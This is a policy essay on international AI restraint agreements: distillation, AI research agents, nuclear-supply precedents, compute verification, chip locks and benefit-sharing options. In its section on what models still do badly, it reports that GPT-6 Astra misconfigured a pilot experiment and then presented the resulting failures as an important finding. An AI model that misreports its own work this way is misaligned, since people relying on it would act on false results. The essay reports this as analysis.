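Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because it usually confirms an existing claim without revealing anything new about how to build a model. Partners can also limit in advance what an inspection reveals. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are even safer because the partners write down what they both already know.

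Shared infrastructure is the hardest to restrict to its intended purpose, especially if it includes computing. Bucknall and colleagues see the danger as limited partly because much research software is already available, so one more package may add little. They also argue that the other partners have a better chance of noticing if the rival uses a shared system for its own advances.

There is a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival without giving away much else. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An AI equivalent might be a tool that confirms a data centre is only running models rather than training them, if engineers could build one that did not also reveal how to train them.

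Sorting research by subject leaves out what people learn from working together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where partners work separately towards a shared goal, from collaboration, where they work on it together. Tacit knowledge probably passes mainly through collaboration. An engineer who spends a year in a frontier laboratory working only on verification will still see how the laboratory organises its experiments and deals with failed runs. A provider could reduce this transfer of knowledge by holding joint projects at a university or a neutral institute, where nobody is training a frontier model.

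The safest areas may also be weak inducements. Few governments would give up frontier AI for a seat on a committee that defines incidents. Expertise in verification should be worth more to them, because a recipient also has to trust the provider's promises, and engineers who can check data centres could check the provider's data centres. This expertise also helps the agreement work, so it would be worth funding even if the recipient did not see it as a reward. A provider should be more careful about sharing methods that make risky models safer to use, since Stafford and colleagues found that small improvements of this kind can tempt rivals to deploy sooner.

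### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It lets a recipient learn from a provider's models without contact with the provider's engineers. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a problem for a provider when a customer uses it to build a competitor.

For a November 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation had spread in China from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's republished version, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers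 had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American officials had already warned Chinese regulators privately, at talks in Chengdu in July, that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

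The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The first account strengthens the case for tighter controls and the second credits Chinese engineers, so each suits whoever gives it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because companies seldom disclose what they trained their models on.

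Distillation has limits on either account. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing. It works best at preserving selected skills in a smaller system. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had further trained an Alibaba model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

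That dependence protects a provider that only wants to stay ahead, but it is much less useful under an agreement that permanently forbids a fixed capability. Suppose a recipient promises not to build models above a certain level and in return gets access to a model well above it. To pass that level, the recipient only needs a student model that exceeds it, even if the student is weaker than the teacher. It could gather the training data through ordinary use before leaving the agreement. It would still need chips and competent engineers, so distillation would help a recipient most if it had already received both.

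### Models that do AI research

Besides distilling a model, a recipient could use it to write training code, run experiments and find out why they fail. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

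A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how often the agents succeed. In October, working without human help, they finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of this change may come from researchers handing over different tasks.

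AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. OpenAI's September figures support this view. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

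The 79% figure may matter more to a recipient. Noticing that a training run is going wrong is the kind of tacit skill that an inexperienced team lacks. OpenAI's staff also say that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at the sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. A foreign team with the same agents might get some of the help that it would otherwise need from experienced colleagues. But OpenAI's agents work with the company's own code and documentation, and its staff know when to overrule them, so a beginner would probably get less help from them.

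EconoTimes also reports a survey that gives a rough idea of what this labour is worth. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If that is right, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, and a team of fixed size works about 1.67 times as fast with agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents had some of the best agents available, so the figure is probably too high for most recipients.

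The hypothetical state from earlier needed 9 months to train a frontier model and fix what went wrong. Suppose that 5 of those months are engineering and 4 are computing. Agents would cut the engineering to 3 months and the whole stage to 7. If the state had no chips, its breakout time would fall only from 24 months to 22, because agents don't speed up buying chips or building a data centre. If it already had a data centre full of chips, its breakout time would fall from 9 months to 7. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on research that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Research labour and chips are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

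### What the models still do badly

Research also takes judgement, and the models are weaker at that. Epoch AI gave six of them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standard they apply to people, with 100% meaning that a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

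They found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably catch this mistake, but a team relying on the agent because it lacked experienced researchers might base its next experiment on the false finding.

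Newer models had not solved the problem by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard on any task in the next round. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The best score in the October round had been 65%, so these weaknesses could shrink quickly.

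For now, AI agents mostly increase the output of people who already know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is wrong. They would help a recipient that has a few dozen good AI researchers much more than one that has none. The value of model access therefore also depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity, but a recipient could get those researchers through the provider's own training programme.

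### When access builds capacity

Model access is a use-only benefit when a hospital uses it to read scans, because if access is cut off, the hospital keeps nothing that helps anyone train a model. If an AI laboratory in the same country uses an identical account to write training software, clean data and test ideas on small models, it can still use the software, data and test results after losing access.

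The recipient can also replace some of the lost labour with open-weight models. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the leading open-weight model roughly matches the cybersecurity skills of the top closed models from six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap in AI research is similar, a recipient that owned chips would lose only the last half-year or so of progress in its agents. A cut-off is therefore less of a threat to the recipient's AI laboratory than to its hospitals, which may have built their daily work around one provider's service.

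How much a customer uses a model is one clue to what it is doing with it. The agents that the median OpenAI researcher used in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is 2,500 times the price of a $20-a-month subscription for a year. Ordinary subscriptions for a whole population could therefore do much less for a national AI laboratory than a single large research account. A customer's total bill is a poor guide, though, because a busy tax office might use as much AI as 100 researchers do. Restricted forms of access matter so much because a provider would have to know who was using the model and for what.

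A benefit can also change after both sides have signed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and by 2025–2026 had agents writing and editing code, sometimes whole files. If a provider had promised a foreign government its best model in 2023, it would have been supplying a writing assistant at first and research labour three years later.

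Testing the models each year would help, but METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A provider that promised the latest models for ten years would be committing to supply research abilities that it cannot yet measure. If it promised a fixed list of services instead, it could decide whether to supply each new ability when it arrived.

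## Benefits that can be used without building capacity

Since the 1970s, nuclear suppliers have tried to give other countries electricity and fuel without the plants that can also make bomb material. They have offered reactors that are harder to use for weapons, guaranteed fuel supplies, sealed machinery, and trade agreements for partners that give up making their own fuel. An AI provider has similar options, and it can also run the AI on computers at home and send only the output abroad. Such benefits suit a provider because, unlike gifts of chips, they don't make it harder over time to persuade the recipient not to build its own frontier AI.

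### Reactors and oil for North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for energy. It shut down a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised to arrange for two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. An international consortium, KEDO, took on both tasks.

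Neither benefit would have been much use for making a bomb. Light-water reactors produce plutonium, but it is harder to extract from their used fuel than from other reactors' used fuel, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. They also run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import.

The deal released the benefits in stages. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* explains that North Korea had to accept full inspections once a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. Its used fuel would leave the country as those parts arrived, and it would dismantle the frozen plants before the second reactor was finished. This schedule protected the provider but let North Korea put off full inspections for years.

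KEDO never finished the reactors. It had planned to complete the first in 2003 but did not start pouring concrete until August 2002. That October, US officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil shipments in November. In December North Korea said it would restart the frozen plants and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO formally abandoned the reactors in 2006.

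The freeze still lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate it, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. The benefits had not brought North Korea any closer to a bomb. It could break out quickly because its old plants and its used fuel, enough for several weapons, were still in the country. Similarly, a state that had a large cluster of chips and received only model subscriptions could break out as quickly as before, unless the agreement also removed or disabled the chips.

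### Fuel without fuel-making

A country that buys reactor fuel and sends it back after use does not need to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) recounts that in 1976 the United States proposed a deal with the Shah's Iran under which it would supply fresh fuel and could buy back the used fuel. Iran's negotiators rejected the draft, and the revolution came before the two sides signed a later one. Russia made a similar deal with Iran in 2005 for the Bushehr power reactor, which began supplying electricity in 2011. The deal made it much harder for Iran to get plutonium from Bushehr, but Iran kept enriching uranium elsewhere.

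Countries often say they need their own enrichment plants in case a supplier cuts them off. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its uranium in 2019, is meant to provide a backup supply in such cases. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A state in good standing with inspectors can buy from it if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The state does not have to give up enrichment to qualify.

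Cleary, writing before the bank existed, doubted that such schemes would persuade anyone. Most countries could already buy fuel easily on the open market, so a guarantee added little. AI differs because a few companies supply the best models and no neutral reserve exists. A guarantee of access to AI could therefore be worth more to a recipient than a guarantee of fuel.

Suppliers can also sell enrichment machines that the buyer may run but not open. The European manufacturer ETC supplies centrifuges on these "black box" terms to plants in France and the United States. The seal protects the design from copying, but the machines would still enrich uranium if the host seized them. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so their plants are weak evidence of how well this arrangement would work in a country that wanted a bomb.

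### Agreements to give up enrichment

The United Arab Emirates is probably the best example of a state getting great value from a technology while giving up the most dangerous part. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel. American officials called this the "Gold Standard" for nuclear cooperation agreements, and Taiwan later accepted the same terms. The UAE then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

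The UAE also obtained a clause that lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that may be better. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented pathway to American enrichment technology and criticises its inspection terms, which cover only sites where the two countries work together. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force in December. A state that accepts benefits without capacity may feel cheated if a neighbour later gets both, so a provider with several recipients has to consider what each will learn about the others' terms.

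Other governments have refused to give up capacity in exchange for other benefits. In 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 fighter aircraft if it gave up reprocessing, but Pakistan carried on. Brazil chose West Germany as its main nuclear supplier in 1975 mainly because the Germans were willing to include an enrichment plant, according to a CIA report that Cleary cites. Cleary concludes that states are most likely to forgo fuel-making if they see their relationship with the United States as vital and believe fuel-making would endanger it. The benefit offered may therefore matter less than the rest of that relationship.

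### Finished results and applications

The AI benefit that builds the least capacity is a finished result, such as a new drug or a better crop variety. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that one secure international institution do advanced AI research and give its members checked scientific breakthroughs but no access to its internal research. Providers can already share finished results. For example, Google DeepMind's free database has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and downloading them doesn't teach the recipient how to train a frontier model.

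A recipient also keeps finished results, such as a vaccine formula, after a cut-off, so a benefit can last without building capacity. For the same reason, finished results give the provider no leverage after delivery. Their main drawback for the recipient is that someone else chooses which problems to work on.

Hosted applications, such as software that reads X-rays or translates court documents, are also ready to use. Doctors who use them learn to interpret the output, which adds almost nothing to a state's ability to build frontier AI. But these applications are worth little without supporting infrastructure such as internet access and electricity. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access to it. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access and that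 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They recommend funding basic digital infrastructure as a promising, low-risk step. Rural internet cables and power lines would make every application more valuable but do very little for a state that needs hundreds of megawatts in one place to train frontier AI.

### Hosted access to general models

A general model is useful to far more people than a single application is, and API access lets local companies build their own products on it. The provider keeps the weights and can limit each customer's use, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and close accounts that appear to be collecting training data. Commercial providers were using all of these methods by 2026, but the methods had not stopped the large-scale distillation that American officials complained of.

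Limiting the number of answers a recipient gets is a weak defence against its using them to train a model. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 of OpenAI's answers to train theirs. A ministry whose 10,000 staff each asked ten questions a day would receive 20 times that number daily, and the provider would struggle to tell which answers someone had saved for training. Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful for training, but also harder for an honest user to check.

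The provider can instead restrict who uses which model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could use limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers would have to register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for approved purposes. Under a restraint agreement, hospitals could use the best model while an AI laboratory in the same country got a weaker one. This would reduce how much the models help AI research, but the provider would have to trust the recipient's government not to use the hospital's account for that research.

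### Managed services and checks on computing jobs

With a managed cloud service, the recipient supplies data and chooses a task, and the provider's software does the rest. A university could adapt a model to a local language this way without controlling the machines or receiving the weights. Cloud companies have sold such services for years. The recipient still learns how to prepare data and test models, and it keeps the cleaned datasets, so it gains more capacity than it would from using an application. The provider can limit this gain by capping the compute each job may use.

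A recipient that wants to run its own software needs more direct access to the hardware. The provider could then check what type of job is running. Large training runs produce constant traffic between chips, which inspectors can look for in network and power data. Inspectors can also limit the connections so that chips can exchange data quickly only within small groups. These measures work less well against reinforcement learning or deliberately disguised jobs.

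The checks also have to be fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier, working at 40% utilisation, could perform that many in about seven hours, so monthly inspections would come far too late. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, with the parties expected to develop tamper-resistant checks on the chips themselves later.

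Outside monitored sites, the draft permits no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training needs approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a forbidden model secretly in a small office, unless the owner can combine many offices or use much better algorithms.

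### Chips that report their location or need permission

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. Software cannot get around this limit, so the owner could cheat only by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the server.

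Verifying chip location is close to practical use. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers estimate where their chips are. Such software would help a provider notice that a recipient had moved or resold chips, but it would not detect a state that broke out of the agreement using chips that were still in their approved building.

Renewable permission would do more. Each chip would need a signed licence from the provider, valid for a limited amount of work, and would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. Cutting off a recipient would then also cut off the chips already delivered. With 30-day licences, a state that seized 100,000 example chips just after renewal could perform about 10²⁶ operations before they stopped. If the provider spread renewals evenly over the month, the state could perform about half as many. This lower figure is roughly a hundredth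 of the estimated compute of the largest training runs in December 2026, but still about 50 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Under such a low limit, the licence would also have to control what the chips could do.

A permission lock has to withstand an owner with plenty of time and good engineers. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts secret keys from the protected areas of modern server processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. A state could spend far more. MIRI's draft describes remote checks on chips as being at an early stage and notes that owners could decline to update their software. A cautious provider would treat permission locks as a way to delay a breakout by an unknown amount.

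Recipients may also value locked chips less than unlocked ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A government that worries about hidden shut-off features is unlikely to welcome chips that openly include them. Even so, it might prefer locked chips at home to rented chips abroad, because its data would stay in the country.

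### Money and shares

Financial benefits need no new technology. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral fund and an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Shares held by a trustee abroad are safer than cash, as long as the recipient can spend only the dividends and loses the shares if it breaks out.

A trust of this kind could become more effective as its value grew, unlike the threat to stop selling chips. In the earlier example of the yearly price of restraint, a breakout penalty of 20 cut the price from 5 to 3. Losing a trust fund worth 20 would have the same effect, provided the recipient believed it would otherwise receive the money. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so recipients know assets held abroad are easy to take away.

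Money is also the least useful benefit to a government that wants a say in the technology. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* contrasts redistributing income after it has been earned, which leaves people dependent, with giving them access to the resources that produce it. Voting shares would partly provide that access, although a small shareholder rarely has much influence over decisions.

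### What existing proposals offer

MIRI's draft comes closest to offering states the use of AI without helping them build more capable models. It would preserve access to current, safe AI applications while stopping work on more capable models. To attract reluctant states, MIRI suggests offering technical assistance, help with the cost of monitoring, and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications. States outside the agreement would be unable to buy advanced chips.

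Members would still keep many chips at home, in monitored clusters under their own control. The draft concedes that this might make breakout time too short. It estimates that if the parties instead decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a state might need ten years or more to rebuild. It lets members keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and willingness to enforce the agreement. The year-long notice period would not help much, because a state that meant to break out would be unlikely to cooperate.

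Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes the opposite approach: only states that regulate frontier AI and accept international safeguards could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. Belfield would start with a registry of chips, then add audits, and then require security features on the chips, which could include location checks and remote enforcement. He relies on chips going out of date so quickly that a state cut off from new ones could not stay at the frontier. This suits his agreement because members may train frontier models under supervision, but it would be much riskier in an agreement that permanently forbade a fixed capability.

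The Oxford framework for benefit-sharing, by Adan and colleagues, discusses capacity-building alongside non-proliferation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), written for India's AI summit in February 2026, is more detailed and recommends shared public infrastructure with compute credits, open-weight models, datasets in many languages, and training for government teams and developers. Most of these would give the recipient lasting skills, but in working with efficient models for farming, health or schools. They would do little for a state's frontier programme unless the compute credits were very large.

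Earlier drafts left open what form the benefits would take. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) calls only for its parties to work in good faith on ways to distribute the benefits of safe AI, which a recipient could not enforce.

### The recipients' objection

A government might see even a generous package of subscriptions as too little in return for giving up the right to develop frontier AI. If its hospitals, schools and tax offices came to rely on a foreign model, the provider could threaten to withdraw it over a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. It could also raise the price or change how the model answers questions about a disputed border. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper for the G7 countries, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call present access to AI "fragile and reversible". Dennis and colleagues add that a provider might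 forbid recipients to develop competing models, or require them to use its own company's cloud.

The history of nuclear supply gives recipients good reason to worry about being cut off. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium, the year before Brazil bought its enrichment plant from West Germany. Iran had paid for a 10% share in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but after its revolution it never received the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

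Many states also object to unequal rules on principle. Non-nuclear states often regard the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of what they received for giving up the bomb. The United States has avoided saying whether this right includes making fuel, Cleary writes. When American officials proposed that Iran share a reprocessing plant with its neighbours, the US ambassador reported that Iranians resented the plan as a device for international control. An AI agreement that offered only the use of AI would ask more of states than the treaty does, because it would restrict a technology that affects nearly every part of an economy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for equality among countries in developing AI as well as in applying it.

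Capacity also lets a recipient respond if the provider breaks the agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran still had centrifuges, so it could put pressure on the other parties by enriching more. A state with only hosted access could only protest. Stafford and Trager's model supports the recipients on this point, because in it shared technology gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. A provider that removes every means of breakout also removes much of its own incentive to keep providing the benefits.

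### Guaranteed supply, joint ownership and staged release

Many recipients could not afford to build a frontier model, so they would depend on foreign AI with or without an agreement. Their only realistic choice is whether that dependence comes with guarantees. This weakens the objection for poor countries, but much less for states such as Saudi Arabia or France, which have the money or the engineers to attempt more.

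Bioni and colleagues want binding access rights, continuity clauses and more than one supplier. An agreement could add a version of the fuel bank, in which a neutral body kept a copy of the model and ran it for the recipient if the provider stopped without good cause. The copy would need regular replacement, since models become outdated much faster than uranium does, and the neutral body would need many chips and excellent security. The guarantee would also have to end if the recipient broke out, or the provider would lose its main threat against breaking out. The fuel bank requires recipients to be in good standing with inspectors, and an AI agreement could set a similar condition, though it would need a panel that both sides trusted to decide who had broken it.

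*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards and workloads that a customer can move from one supplier to another. A recipient could then leave a supplier that tried to coerce it. It could also switch suppliers to escape punishment for a breakout, unless all the suppliers had agreed to cut it off. Being able to switch is therefore safest when the suppliers belong to the same agreement.

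Joint ownership gives the recipient a say in how a facility is run, as well as access to its services. Its value depends heavily on where the facility is. Eurodif was in France, so France could withhold the fuel from its Iranian partner. Kissinger noted that if a shared plant were in Iran, the host could expel its foreign partner, and the partner might not protest for fear of harming its other interests. In private he called the idea of multinational plants a "fraud". For AI, the owners could put a shared data centre in a third country, give each owner a vote on prices and service, and leave its operation to the provider's engineers.

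Bioni and colleagues go further, proposing that like-minded countries build frontier models together so that they need not choose between dependence and self-sufficiency. This would do the most for self-determination. But each country's engineers would return home with experience in building frontier models, which a restraint agreement is meant to limit.

A provider can also release more capable benefits in stages. It might begin with applications and hosted models, then hand over the weights of small specialised models, and later those of older general ones. The provider could give up little by doing this, because the best downloadable models are already only months behind the frontier. If a recipient can download a better model than the provider's two-year-old one, receiving that one adds almost no capacity, although the recipient would still welcome training and support. The releases would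 have to stop at any fixed limit in the agreement. The Agreed Framework tied full inspections to a construction project that fell years behind, so releases should also depend on events that neither side can easily delay.

### The benefits compared

The table lists benefits from least to most added capacity. The order is a judgement that assumes the recipient lacks both chips and experience with large training runs, and that export controls work reasonably well. Cash would belong near the bottom if the recipient could buy chips freely, and training would add less than its position suggests if the recipient already had experienced engineers.

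| Benefit | Capacity added | Value to the recipient | What remains after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished scientific results | Almost none | High for the problems they address | All of it |
| Hosted applications | Almost none | High where people have electricity and internet access | The work already done |
| Shares held in trust | Very little | Moderate, since most of the value stays out of reach | Dividends already paid |
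| Internet cables and local power lines | Little | Very high where they are missing | The cables and lines |
| Small specialised models, with weights | Little | Moderate to high | Working copies |
| Hosted access to general models | Little in an office, more in an AI laboratory | High | Saved answers and software |
| Managed cloud services | Moderate | High for local developers | Datasets, test results and some experience |
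| Cash | Moderate, but depends on what is for sale | Very high | Whatever it bought |
| Remote rental of raw machines | Considerable | High for skilled developers | Trained models, code and experience |
| Chips at home that need renewed permission | Considerable, and large if the lock fails | High, less the worry about foreign control | Working chips until the permission ends |
| Training and joint research on large models | Large | Very high | Nearly all of it |
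| Chips at home without a lock | Very large | Very high | The chips |
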